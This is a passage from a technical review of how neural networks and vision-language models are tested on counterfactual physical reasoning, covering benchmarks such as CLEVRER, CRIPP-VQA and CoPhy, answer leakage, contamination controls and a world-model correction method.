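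A simpler version of the method uses the graph to correct a system's answers without rerunning the simulation. Applied to NS-DR, it raised the counterfactual score from 42.2% to 78.3% without retraining any networks. The graph was enough to decide about 62% of the answer options, and NS-DR's accuracy on those rose from 75% to 95%. This version can make mistakes, for example when removing one object changes the path of a second, which then hits a third that the graph treats as unaffected, but Ishay and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

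Their best system reached 90.72%. It built on VRDP, an earlier hybrid that had scored 84.3% by fitting a physics engine to each video. People wrote the equations in that engine, so these scores measure how well a system can answer counterfactual questions once it has the right laws. They are not evidence that a network can learn the laws.

### Hidden masses

In CRIPP-VQA, a test made by Patel and colleagues, each object has a mass of either 2 or 14, and heavy objects rebound differently from light ones. The questions are about replacing or adding an object, as well as removing one.

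MONet could not separate the objects in these videos, which have more complex textures and shadows than CLEVRER's. Patel and colleagues therefore gave Aloe a different object detector and a pretrained language model's word embeddings. The modified network still did much worse than the original had done on CLEVRER:

| Change to the scene | Modified Aloe, per question | Network that sees only the question |
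|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| Replace an object | 22.1% | 17.6% |
| Add an object | 39.7% | 15.9% |

Six human volunteers scored about 79% on the counterfactual questions. The network could usually recognise the first collision that would occur if an object were removed (91% per option) but was much worse with later ones (62%). Patel and colleagues attribute this to mass, which determines where objects go after they collide. But later collisions are harder to predict even when all the masses are equal, because errors accumulate. The network also had only 4,000 training videos, compared with CLEVRER's 10,000.

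They also tested the network on scenes with a new mass, no friction, faster objects or two objects moving at the start. Its accuracy fell close to chance on questions about removing objects but barely changed on questions about adding them.

Even in CRIPP-VQA, a network may not need to infer an object's mass from the video. Objects that look the same always have the same mass, so a network could learn in training that every teal aluminium cube is light and then recognise one on sight. In *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) survey 16 tests and count a variable as "relational" only if it can't be read from an object's appearance and becomes apparent only when objects interact. By their classification, only CoPhy and ComPhy have such variables. In ComPhy, objects can also attract or repel each other.

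### General-purpose models

Researchers have since also used physics questions to test general-purpose models. In an early example, Ishay and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of simulated scenes from another test, CRAFT, and asked them questions such as whether a triangle would still land in a basket if someone removed a circle. GPT-3.5 answered 52% of the easier set correctly, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4 answered 78% correctly.

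When the causal graph indicated that removing an object made no difference, Ishay and colleagues rewrote the question to ask only what had happened. GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions rose from 58% to 92%, so it could often report an event but not recognise that the removal left it unchanged. GPT-4 scored about 93% with either wording.

By 2026, *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text, could attempt CLEVRER directly. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on 1,000 CLEVRER videos without training them on the task. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, later used the same number of videos and questions. The table gives accuracy per question.

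| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.19% | 25.40% | 9.75% | 11.26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the video | 27.00% | 24.68% | 10.07% | 19.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.32% | 42.71% | 16.63% | 34.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.90% | 61.76% | 25.37% | 45.47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.21% | 85.71% | 51.33% | 67.24% |
| PhysMind | 76.97% | 66.96% | 70.58% | 72.55% |
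| Asking the World | 83.87% | 88.60% | 75.16% | 80.82% |

GPT-5.5 did far better than the Gemini models, although it received only eight still frames from each video and they received the whole video. OpenAI now has stronger models, which may do even better.

PhysMind and Asking the World both use Gemini 3 Flash to operate a simulator. In PhysMind, Gemini calls other programs to find the objects, reconstruct their shapes and track their motion. PhysMind then fits equations for friction and collisions to this motion to estimate each object's starting velocity and friction, how bouncy the collisions are, and the ratios between masses. For a counterfactual question, it removes the object named in the question and recalculates the motion with the same estimates. These steps are abduction, action and prediction, carried out with equations that people supplied.

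PhysMind beat GPT-5.5 by 19.25 points on counterfactual questions but trailed it by 18.75 points on predictive ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict what happens next by extending motion it has already seen, whereas removing an object can lead to collisions that never appear in the video. They examined PhysMind's errors in 100 scenes and traced 92% to its reconstruction of the scene and its motion, and few to how it used a correct simulation.

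PhysMind's advantage was much smaller in Physion++, where a model must infer hidden properties such as mass or friction and then predict whether two objects will touch. PhysMind was right in 59.64% of 384 trials and GPT-5.5 in 58.07%, a difference of six trials. Random guessing would be right in about half of the trials.

In Asking the World, the model also chooses what kind of physics to simulate, such as rigid objects, cloth or fluids. The system did better than GPT-5.5 overall on ContPhy, a test with fluids and other materials that change shape, but was 6.46 points behind on the test's counterfactual questions. On 60 videos of real scenes, it scored 71.67% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.33%. It scored 85% on the counterfactual questions about the billiards videos.

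Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, used a video-generating network as the simulator instead of hand-written equations. For a question such as where a fluid would flow if someone removed a stick, an image editor removes the stick from the starting picture, the video network generates what happens next, and a vision-language model answers from the video. They compared this method with *chain-of-thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

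Simulation scored 10 points higher than chain-of-thought on counterfactual questions about fluids when the vision-language model was Gemini 3 Pro, and 17 points higher when it was the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Chain-of-thought was better on questions about the properties of objects, by as much as 27 points for bouncing balls. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose a method for each question. With Gemini 3 Pro, the network sent 48% of counterfactual questions and 28% of property questions to the simulator, and the combination did better on average than either method alone.

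The simulated videos were still unreliable. When Gemini 3 Pro used them to answer the fluid counterfactuals, its best score was 54%, with half marks for partly correct answers. The method also has no separate abduction step, which would estimate a hidden property, such as a ball's elasticity, from the original video and carry the estimate over to the new one.

Small models can also do well on CLEVRER if they are trained on its questions. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a model with three billion parameters scored 90.6% per option across all four question types when it answered directly, while a matching version that first wrote out its reasoning scored 73.9%. As with Aloe, high scores after such training show that a network can learn the task from the answers to its questions.

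Tests with real videos are more varied, but their answers are less certain. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask, for example, what would happen if an icy surface were a cobbled road. They have no simulator to rerun the scene, so they generate several possible outcomes, rank them and take the highest-ranked as the candidate for the correct answer. They report that current models have substantial limitations in physical reasoning. However, nobody can observe the true outcome of a counterfactual, so a model can lose marks on these questions for disagreeing with a judgement about what would happen.

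### What general-purpose models have learned from

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the old claim that today's models learn statistical correlations and not causal knowledge based on physics. General-purpose models are a poor test of that claim because they are trained on more than observations of the world.

Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that the text such models learn from already contains causal information. A model that has read about Newton's laws might apply them to CLEVRER without having learned them from observing motion.

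Developers also use reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers or successful actions. Rewards for actions carry information about interventions, and rewards for answering causal questions can train a model much as CLEVRER's answers trained Aloe. Since developers rarely publish all their training data, outsiders can't tell how much of this information a model received. They also can't rule out that it trained on CLEVRER itself, which has been public for years.

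A high score therefore doesn't show that learning from observations is enough, and a low score doesn't show that it isn't, because the model may have misunderstood the video. GPT-5.5, for instance, was given only eight frames and could easily miss a collision that happened between two of them. But errors in perceiving the video can't easily explain why it judged 91% of predictive options correctly and only 77% of counterfactual ones, since the input was of the same kind for both.

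Yang and colleagues separated seeing from reasoning more directly. In 100 scenes, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the motion that PhysMind had reconstructed but did not let it run the simulation. It got 61% of predictive questions right but only 16% of counterfactual ones, about the same as it scored from the videos alone. With the simulation, it got 72% of the counterfactual questions right. For this model, the main difficulty was working out how the objects would have moved after the change.

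## Answer leakage

Aloe's score of 75.6% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions is good evidence of counterfactual reasoning only if Aloe could not have reached it by a shortcut. There are three main shortcuts. The wording of a question and its options can give away the answer. The answer can be the same for the unaltered video, so describing that video is enough. And a network trained on thousands of answered counterfactual questions can learn rules that work for that kind of question without learning how objects move in general.

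### Questions that a description can answer

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues examine how many of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions depend on the change they describe. Their program uses the true record of each video to work out which objects influenced which. In about 47% of the questions, the removed object never hit anything, so removing it does not affect the others. In the remaining 53%, it did hit something, but about 45% of those questions still have the same answer as they would for the real video. For example, the removed object might be a cube that hits a sphere late in the video, while all the answer options are about earlier collisions between other objects.

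A program that ignored the removal and perfectly reported what happened in the video would therefore score about

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.45 ≈ 0.71,

or 71% per question. No system before Aloe came close to this. The best of them, DCL, scored 46.5%, and NS-DR scored 42.2%. Ishay and colleagues later improved NS-DR by taking answers from the video wherever possible, but their method first checks that the removed object could not have affected the collision in question, which is a reasonable step in causal reasoning. A program that only describes the video never makes that check, and still gets 71%.

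GPT-5.5's 51% in 2026 is also below this mark, although the comparison is approximate because that test used only 1,000 of the videos. The overall score doesn't show whether a system is reasoning about removals or describing the video, because a system that did either with some mistakes could score in this range.

### Aloe on the hard questions

Ding and colleagues therefore tested Aloe separately on the questions that a description gets wrong. These make up 0.53 × 0.55, or about 29%, of the total. Aloe answered 59.8% of them correctly. Combining this with its overall score gives an estimate for the easier 71%:

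(75.6 − 0.29 × 59.8) / 0.71 ≈ 82%.

Ding and colleagues do not report this figure. It could be off by several points because the shares are rounded and Aloe's overall score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs.

Ding and colleagues chose the hard questions so that a network that only described the video would get all of them wrong. Guessing gets about 10% of all counterfactual questions right. Aloe's 59.8% on the hard questions is therefore strong evidence that it took the removal into account. The gap between 82% and 59.8% may mean that Aloe sometimes only described the video, but the hard questions also require more steps, which would probably lower its score anyway.

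The result doesn't show that Aloe simulated how the objects would have moved. Some questions about removals can be answered with simple rules about which objects hit which, as Rovai (2026), in *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*, demonstrates. Rovai's program works from CLEVRER's own records of each video and uses two rules:

- If a collision happened in the video, trace the chain of earlier collisions that led to it. The collision disappears if the removed object is anywhere in that chain.
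- If two objects did not collide in the video, they will collide after the removal only if the removed object had hit both of them.

This program got 59.85% of all the counterfactual questions right without calculating any new motion. The similarity to Aloe's 59.8% is a coincidence, because Aloe's figure covers only the hard questions.

When the removed object hit nothing, Rovai's rules give the same answers as a description. If they got all of those questions right, they got only about 24% of the others right, compared with 45% for a description, probably because the first rule cancels too much. A ball that loses a slight nudge may still hit the same target. On the same assumption, the rules got at most about 44% of the hard questions right, so Aloe probably learned something better than these two rules. It could still have learned more detailed rules of the same sort, perhaps using each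 object's direction of motion.

The chain-tracing method alone answered 99.86% of CLEVRER's explanatory questions, because CLEVRER uses the same chains to define causes.

### Clues in the wording

The usual test for clues in the wording is to hide the video. Yi and colleagues did this by training an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on CLEVRER's questions and answers alone. On counterfactual questions, it judged 53.8% of options correctly, slightly better than the 50.1% from random guessing. But it got every option right on only 3.1% of these questions, compared with 10.3% for guessing.

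The LSTM scored worse than random guessing per question because of how CLEVRER balances its options. Suppose a question has two correct options and two incorrect ones. Tossing a coin for each option gets all four right one time in sixteen. A network that can't distinguish the options and marks them all correct gets half the options right but never the whole question. Always giving the most common answer scored 50.2% per option and 1.0% per question, and the LSTM's results were similar. The score per option is therefore a better measure of leakage, and it suggests a small amount. The low score per question doesn't show that the questions are especially resistant to guessing.

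To limit this leakage, Yi and colleagues generated every possible question for each video, then selected a sample in which the answers were balanced and as unrelated as possible to the wording. The LSTM's result makes it unlikely that simple patterns in the wording explain Aloe's success. But the LSTM can't see the video, so this test can't reveal the shortcut that scores 71%, which depends on describing the video.

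Finding no leakage on one type of question doesn't rule it out on another. Without the video, Gemini 3 Flash did no better than guessing on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, but it scored 27% on the explanatory ones, more than three times the rate for guessing and more than half its score with the video.

Whether the network has trained on similar questions also matters. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied VSI-Bench, a spatial reasoning test that, like CLEVRER, uses question templates. The right answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". They trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement may not have depended on the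 video.

A model that hasn't been trained on a test's questions can miss such patterns completely. Brown and colleagues propose dividing the questions into five groups, training a text-only model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every group has been used for testing. Before training, their model scored about 25% without images on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a test whose makers had selected questions that require an image. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 5.4 on MMStar. Yi and colleagues trained their LSTM on CLEVRER's questions, but it was weak at processing language by current standards, and Gemini 3 Flash, which is far better at this, had no such training. A text-only version of a modern model, trained on CLEVRER's questions, would be a stricter test than either.

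Clues in the wording are common in other video tests. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 of them, covering many skills besides causal reasoning. On 35, at least one method that never used a video frame came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video. On some of these, Gemini itself did little better than chance, so its score was easy to match. Methods without video came this close on 19% of the tests released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since. Song and colleagues suggest that newer tests are more vulnerable because their makers use language models to write questions and answers.

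Some correct answers without the video are lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% with the images and videos removed. Over three attempts without them, it got 67 tasks right at least once but only four right every time. This pattern looks like guessing, since consistent success would have suggested a clue in the text.

### Training on the answers

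CLEVRER has about 37,000 counterfactual questions, and half of its videos are for training, so Aloe trained on roughly 18,000 of these questions with their correct answers. All of the questions are about removing an object. Because the answers describe altered scenes, Aloe's score can't show whether predicting ordinary motion is enough to answer counterfactual questions.

Such answers can also teach a rule that is too narrow. Suppose a network trains only on questions about how far a ball pushed at speed 1 on the tilted table would have rolled at speed 2. A ball that rolled 4 would have rolled 6, and a ball that rolled 1 would have rolled 3. The network could get every question right by adding 2 to the distance, without learning anything about speed. If the question changes to speed 3, the right answers are 8 and 5, but this rule still gives 6 and 3.

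*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) investigates what a network learns from counterfactual answers. The team simulated 16,384 clips of a single ball on a pool table and wrote multiple-choice questions about each, some about what happened in the clip and others about what would have happened if the ball had started in a different place or at a different velocity. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on one kind of question and tested them on both.

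| Training | Counterfactual questions | Descriptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Descriptive questions only | 38% | 84% |
| Counterfactual questions only | 70% | 45% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The model trained on counterfactual questions was only slightly better at describing the clips than the untrained one. The team had expected that a model able to predict what would have happened could also describe what did. In one example, it reported that the ball had hit a wall when it had not, then correctly predicted the ball's path with its velocity reversed. Cui calls the model a "blind simulator", which has learned how changes described in words lead to outcomes but does not use the video.

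The figures fit that explanation, but also others. The model had never trained on descriptive questions, so it might have extracted the ball's position and velocity from the video without learning to use them for a different kind of question. Training on descriptive questions didn't transfer well either. It raised the counterfactual score by 11 points, while training on counterfactuals raised the descriptive score by 7. Small models may simply transfer poorly after narrow training.

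The 45% result gives Cui some support. Anyone who can simulate a ball from a changed starting point should be able to simulate it from the real one and work out whether it hit a wall, so a model that had learned a general simulation might be expected to do better. But a model can use the video and still fail to apply a skill to a new kind of question.

Removing the video would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still scored close to 70%, the questions and options must contain enough information to answer most of the questions. If its score fell to about 25%, it must have been using the video. Cui reports no such test. Researchers could also pair each question with a different clip that changes the right answer, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

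Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, found a similar disconnect between descriptive and counterfactual accuracy in models they had not trained on counterfactual questions. They tested six vision-language models on 100 CLEVRER videos, with one question of each type per video. GPT-4o's accuracy on descriptive questions was 59.1% on videos where it got the counterfactual question fully right and 54.1% where it got that question fully wrong. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 56.3% and 58.0%. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that the models' skills are fragmented.

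This is weak evidence, however. The models were close to guessing on the counterfactual questions, and lucky guesses would not depend on how well a model processed the video. Each model also got only 9 to 21 of the counterfactual questions fully right, and the descriptive questions required a written answer while the others were multiple choice. Still, the study suggests that a disconnect like CausalPool's need not come from training on counterfactuals.

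Scoring both skills together is one way to discourage models that are good at only one. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that balance accuracy on factual and counterfactual questions. On such a measure, CausalPool's 70% would count for less because the other score is 45%.

### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scoring method to make shortcuts useless. The benchmark has about 55,000 questions on videos from nine sources, including robot recordings and psychology experiments. Each video is paired with a very similar-looking one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model scores only if it answers both correctly.

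A model that ignores the videos gives the same answer to both, so it always gets one right and one wrong and scores zero. Random guessing scores 25%. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model in 2025 scored 40.2%. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports a score of 44.5% for a system built on V-JEPA 2, Meta's video-prediction network.

Scoring by pairs can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary score hides. Suppose a model understands 40% of the pairs and answers the rest from the wording alone. It judges both videos correctly in the pairs it understands and one of the two in every other pair. Its ordinary score is therefore 70%, although it understands only 40% of the pairs.

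Another way to remove clues in the wording is to test video networks without connecting them to a language model, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) does. The paper trains a small classifier on each network's internal activations to judge whether a video is physically plausible, then scores the judgements on Krojer and colleagues' pairs. This avoids crediting the video network with knowledge that came from training on language.

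Pairs could also catch a model that only describes the video, though neither method was designed for counterfactual questions. A test could use a single video and ask whether two objects would still collide, first with one object removed and then with another. If only one of the removals prevents the collision, a model that ignores the removals will give the same answer twice and score zero. A simulator can easily produce such pairs by rerunning the scene without each object in turn and keeping the cases where the outcomes differ.

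### Public test sets

The answers to even a well-designed test can leak into a model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. Public tests such as CLEVRER are especially at risk because developers collect training data from the internet.

One defence is to keep the answers private. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* does this for 344 of the videos in IntPhys 2 and 793 of the question pairs in CausalVQA, two tests of physical reasoning. Researchers submit their models' answers, and the site returns a score.

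Keeping answers private doesn't prevent every kind of overlap. Song and colleagues found that about a tenth of the questions in their audit used videos that also appeared in another test. In 63 of the 115 tests, at least half the questions were near-duplicates of others in the same test, so a model that had seen some of the answers could use them to guess the rest. Brown and colleagues' model never trained on the test questions, but it improved because its training questions came from the same templates.

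In simulated physics, researchers can generate new scenes after a model has finished training, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the new test will still contain any patterns that the scene generator or the question templates produce every time.

### Controls for counterfactual tests

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends several controls for video tests in general, including giving a model only the text, giving it only a single frame, and shuffling the frames. Shuffling is a useful check in physics, where the order of frames shows which way things are moving. In the 51 tests where Song and colleagues shuffled the frames, models typically kept about 96% of their score. Counterfactual questions require further controls, because a model can process the whole video correctly and still ignore the hypothetical change.

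A *question-only* control should use a strong language model trained on questions from the same templates, without the videos. Researchers should report its accuracy per option as well as per question, because per-question accuracy can be misleading, as it is for CLEVRER's LSTM. If the full system does little better than this control, its score is weak evidence that it can reason about physics.

The *video-only* control instead hides which object is removed. The model sees the video and the options, but "Without the red cube, which event will happen?" becomes "Without one of the objects, which event will happen?" On CLEVRER, a model could still score about 71% on such questions by choosing the events that happen in the video. It might do better after training, by learning which kinds of collision usually still happen when an object is removed.

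Researchers can find the score for *answering as if nothing had changed* without a network. The simulator already has both the real outcome and the altered one, so they can grade the real outcome as if it were a model's answer. They should then report results separately for the questions where the two outcomes differ, as Ding and colleagues did. Few others have done so for CLEVRER, which makes it hard to compare Aloe's 59.8% with the results of later systems.

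A network trained on answers should be tested on *held-out intervention types*, which are kinds of change that never appear in the training questions. CLEVRER doesn't allow this test because its counterfactual questions only remove objects. With CRIPP-VQA, a network could, for example, be trained on questions about removing objects and tested on questions about adding them. Yang and colleagues go further with PhysMind, which isn't trained on CLEVRER's questions. It receives only the video and the question, not CLEVRER's records of the motion, although people supplied its equations.

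A network could fail on a new kind of change only because the altered scene looks unfamiliar. A fair test on the tilted table would include ordinary runs at speed 3 in the training data but no counterfactual questions about speed 3. The network would then have seen how far balls at that speed roll on each kind of table, and would have to work out which kind the original run was on.

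## Predicting how a scene would have unfolded

A network that has to output the altered motion has no answer options to take clues from. It can still use other shortcuts, such as copying the original run. Some of these tests also don't require any counterfactual reasoning.

Many tests called "counterfactual" change the starting scene or the action and have the network predict what happens next. These are tests of interventions. A test of counterfactuals must also show the network how the original run turned out and keep the same hidden disturbance in the changed run.

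*CG-World* (2026), a dataset for world models, separates interventions from counterfactuals. Its "action intervention" runs start from a fixed state and change the action. A "strict counterfactual" run must also start from a fully recorded run and keep that run's hidden conditions and every mechanism the change doesn't affect.

### CoPhy

CoPhy, the collection of paired simulated runs, meets this stricter standard. Baradel and colleagues label the original starting image A, its outcome B, the altered start C and the altered outcome D. A network must use A, B and C to predict the objects' positions in D over six seconds. The towers have three or four cubes, the ball scenes have two to six balls, and in the collision scenes a moving object hits a stationary one. In C, an object has been moved or, in some tower and ball scenes, removed.

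"CoPhy: Counterfactual Learning of Physical Dynamics" introduces a network, CoPhyNet, that works in two stages. The first finds the objects in each frame of the original run and condenses each object's motion into a list of numbers that estimates its hidden properties. The second starts from the altered image and uses these estimates to predict the motion step by step. This follows the order of abduction, action and prediction.

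For comparison, Baradel and colleagues trained an existing network, the Interaction Network, to predict from the altered start alone, so it answers only the question about an intervention. Two other baselines involve no learning. One predicts that nothing moves from the altered start, and the other predicts the same outcome as in the original scene. The table shows average squared errors in position, which are comparable only within a column.

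| Method | What it uses | Three-block towers | Four balls | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the altered start | C | 0.470 | 6.538 | 4.370 |
| Copy the original outcome | B | 0.601 | 2.688 | 0.665 |
| Interaction Network | C | 0.318 | 4.785 | 0.701 |
| CoPhyNet | A, B and C | 0.294 | 1.978 | 0.173 |

For balls and collisions, copying the original outcome beat the Interaction Network, so answering as if nothing had changed works fairly well here, as it does on CLEVRER. CoPhyNet's error was lower than the copy's by 26% for balls and 74% for collisions, so it had learned more than copying. But some of its advantage probably came from learning the objects' initial speeds, which a single image doesn't show. Showing every network two frames of the altered start would separate this benefit from that of inferring mass and friction.

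Towers start at rest, so they are a cleaner test of hidden properties, and CoPhyNet's error on them was only about 8% lower than the Interaction Network's. CoPhyNet correctly predicted whether a block would stay in place 76.8% of the time. A network given only the altered start was correct 71.8% of the time, and the same network was correct 85.4% of the time when also given the true hidden values. Using the original run therefore provided a little over a third of the improvement gained from knowing those values. Still, a simple classifier could identify both the mass and the friction of a block from CoPhyNet's estimates of the hidden properties about 66% of the time, against 25% by chance.

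Baradel and colleagues also asked 100 people online to click where the blocks of a three-block tower would end up. Their average error was 58.6 pixels when they saw only the altered start and 54.5 when they also saw the original run. CoPhyNet's was 28.3. But beating people on this task means little, because assuming that the tower stays up gives an error of only 32.8.

CoPhyNet never received the masses or friction coefficients, but it trained on complete pairs of runs, with the true positions in the altered run as targets. Each pair shows how objects with the same hidden properties move from two different starting states, which is the information missing from the example with U and 1 − U. CoPhyNet's results are therefore evidence that a network can learn from such pairs to infer a hidden property and use it to predict the altered run. They don't show that it could learn this from unpaired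 runs.

One could collect similar pairs without a simulator by stacking the same blocks twice. This would keep lasting properties such as mass the same, but it wouldn't reproduce a passing gust of wind.

### Predicting from pixels

CoPhyNet also needed the objects' true positions during training. In Filtered-CoPhy, by Janny and colleagues, a network trains on video alone and must generate the altered video, which is 150 frames long. The hidden values are the masses and, in the ball and collision scenes, the starting velocities. Janny and colleagues tested whether the original run determines the answer, and discarded scenes in which changing an object's mass would never affect the altered outcome. They also recorded 25 frames per second instead of CoPhy's five, because at the lower rate a collision can start and finish between two frames.

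The network learns to represent each image as a set of points, plus a few numbers for shape and orientation. It estimates the hidden values from how the points move in the original video, predicts how they would move from the altered start, and turns the predicted points back into images.

The model's squared error on the points was about half that of the better copying baseline for towers (9.6 against 20.0, in thousandths). The improvement was smaller for collisions (5.1 against 7.6) and for balls (36.1 against 44.3). Ordinary measures of image quality can fail to reflect such differences because most of each frame is motionless background. On one of these measures, a video network given only a single frame of the altered scene was competitive with the model. Janny and colleagues therefore added a score for the areas around moving objects.

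Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, had also done without position labels. Their network summarises each object in an image as a list of numbers, estimates constant hidden factors such as mass and gravity, and uses both to predict the next summary. They report better predictions on CoPhy and faster learning on PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles.

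Li and colleagues also prove an identification theorem, but it assumes the hardest step, namely that the estimate converges to the true hidden factors and that those factors account for every common cause of one state and the next. Under these assumptions, the theorem identifies the probability of later observations after someone sets the state, averaged over the hidden factors. This answers a question about an intervention, although they describe their aim as predicting what would have happened.

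### Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* offers a way to answer counterfactual questions without any altered runs in training. Its main example is a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. An ordinary world model can predict where each heading leads on average over the possible currents. Once the boat has moved, the gap between its actual and predicted positions shows how unusual the current's push was. The method assumes that the gap would have been the same on another heading:

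estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a).

Here, s is the situation before the action, a is the action taken, a′ is the alternative, and μ is the world model's prediction. The method needs only two predictions from a trained network.

It works on the tilted table. A network trained on the coin-toss film predicts 2.5 for speed 1 and 4.5 for speed 2.

| What happened at speed 1 | Prediction for speed 2 | Corrected prediction | True answer |
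|---|---|---|---|
| The ball rolled 4 | 4.5 | 4 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6 | 6 |
| The ball rolled 1 | 4.5 | 1 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 3 | 3 |

Both corrected answers are right, although the network has never seen the slope or the same run at two speeds.

The correction is exact here because the effects of speed and slope add. An extra unit of speed lengthens the roll by 2 on either kind of table. More generally, the correction is exact whenever the outcome has the form m(s, a) + q(s, ε), where ε is the hidden disturbance. The second term is the same under both actions, so subtracting one outcome from the other cancels it. This holds however complicated q is, and even if several disturbances could have produced the observed outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no other rule is exact in every system of this form.

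A person has to assume that the effects add. The network does not learn this, because the coin-toss film doesn't show how a run's result at one speed relates to its result at the other. The network estimates the average effect of the action, and the assumption turns that average into a counterfactual. The method therefore doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem.

The average effect must also be causal. With predictions learned from the operator's logbook, the correction would give 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 for a ball that would have rolled 6. Predictions learned from a boat's log would have the same problem if the skipper had felt the current and steered against it.

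### Why short steps make the correction accurate

Few physical systems are exactly additive, but many are close to it over a short time. If an action and a disturbance act as separate forces, each can change the other's effect only by moving the object somewhere else, and the object doesn't move far in a short time.

Suppose a current pushes 10% harder for every metre farther east, and that after one second the boat would be two metres farther east on one heading than on another. The two paths are one metre apart on average during that second, so the current's push differs between them by about 10%, and the correction for drift is off by about the same amount. Squaring this error gives the share of the drift's variance that the correction leaves unexplained, about 1%. Over half a second, the paths are only half a metre apart on average, so the error is about 5% and the unexplained share about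 0.25%.

The general bound is O(h²), where h is the duration of the step. Both the action and the disturbance move the object by an amount proportional to h, but the interaction between them is proportional to h². The error relative to the disturbance's own effect is therefore proportional to h, and the relative squared error is proportional to h². For short enough steps, halving h cuts the bound to about a quarter.

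The proof requires smooth motion, separate forces, and disturbances whose effects can be told apart, since otherwise there would be little variance to explain. A matching lower bound shows that, for small h, no other method using unpaired runs and one observed outcome can guarantee a smaller worst-case error across all systems that meet these conditions. How short the step must be depends on the system.

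### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the method on rendered simulations, including a robotic hand, a robot arm, a ball-and-cup toy and a container of liquid. Each movement had a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target position. For each simulation, they trained world models on about 8,000 recorded episodes without any paired runs. To get the true answers, they returned the simulator to the same moment and replayed it with other actions under the same disturbance. They chose the action in each tested step at random, which rules out confounding.

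They scored the predictions by the share of variance explained in quantities such as joint angles and positions. They had set the disturbances to account for about half of this variance, so even a predictor with perfect knowledge of the simulator could explain only 49–51% of it without seeing what had happened. On the four simulations above, the networks explained 38–46% alone and 86–96% with the correction. On a fifth simulation, an underwater vehicle, the corrected score rose from 71–74% to 90–94% with sixteen times as much training data.

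Two controls rule out simpler explanations for the four main results. Copying the observed outcome explained only 7–44% of the variance, so the change of action mattered. When the correction used an outcome from a different disturbance, the score fell to 6% or less, so the correction depended on what had happened in that run.

These scores rely on a small extra network that converts image features into physical quantities. The team trained this network on ordinary frames labelled with the true values. Applying the correction directly to the image features needs no labels and still gave 73–94% on the four simulations.

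The team also tested *hindsight planning*, which means finding an action that would have reached a goal in a past event. Some other action could always have reached the goal under the same disturbance. The planner chose an action, and the simulator replayed the event with it. Planners using the correction reached the goal in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same networks without it. A planner given the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23%, and one given the actual disturbance always succeeded.

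The correction helps with later decisions only if the disturbance lasts. Over three consecutive movements with the same disturbance, it raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each movement had a new disturbance, the success rate changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the success rate fell by 4–15 points, because the planner was correcting for errors that did not recur.

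### Where the correction fails

The method fails when a disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it. Suppose a worn launcher on a level table delivers either all or half of the speed on its dial, equally often, and the ball rolls 4 units for each unit of speed delivered. At setting 3 it rolls 12 or 6, averaging 9, and at setting 1 it rolls 4 or 2, averaging 3. A ball that rolled 12 at setting 3 must have received the full speed, so it would have rolled 4 at setting 1. The correction gives 12 + 3 − 9 = 6, which is farther from 4 than the plain average of 3. Shorter steps don't help, because the fault scales the action from the first instant.

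The same thing happened with the robotic hand when the team gave it a fault that scaled its commands. The uncorrected networks explained 41–42% of the variance. With the correction, the score fell to about −12%, which is worse than always predicting the average.

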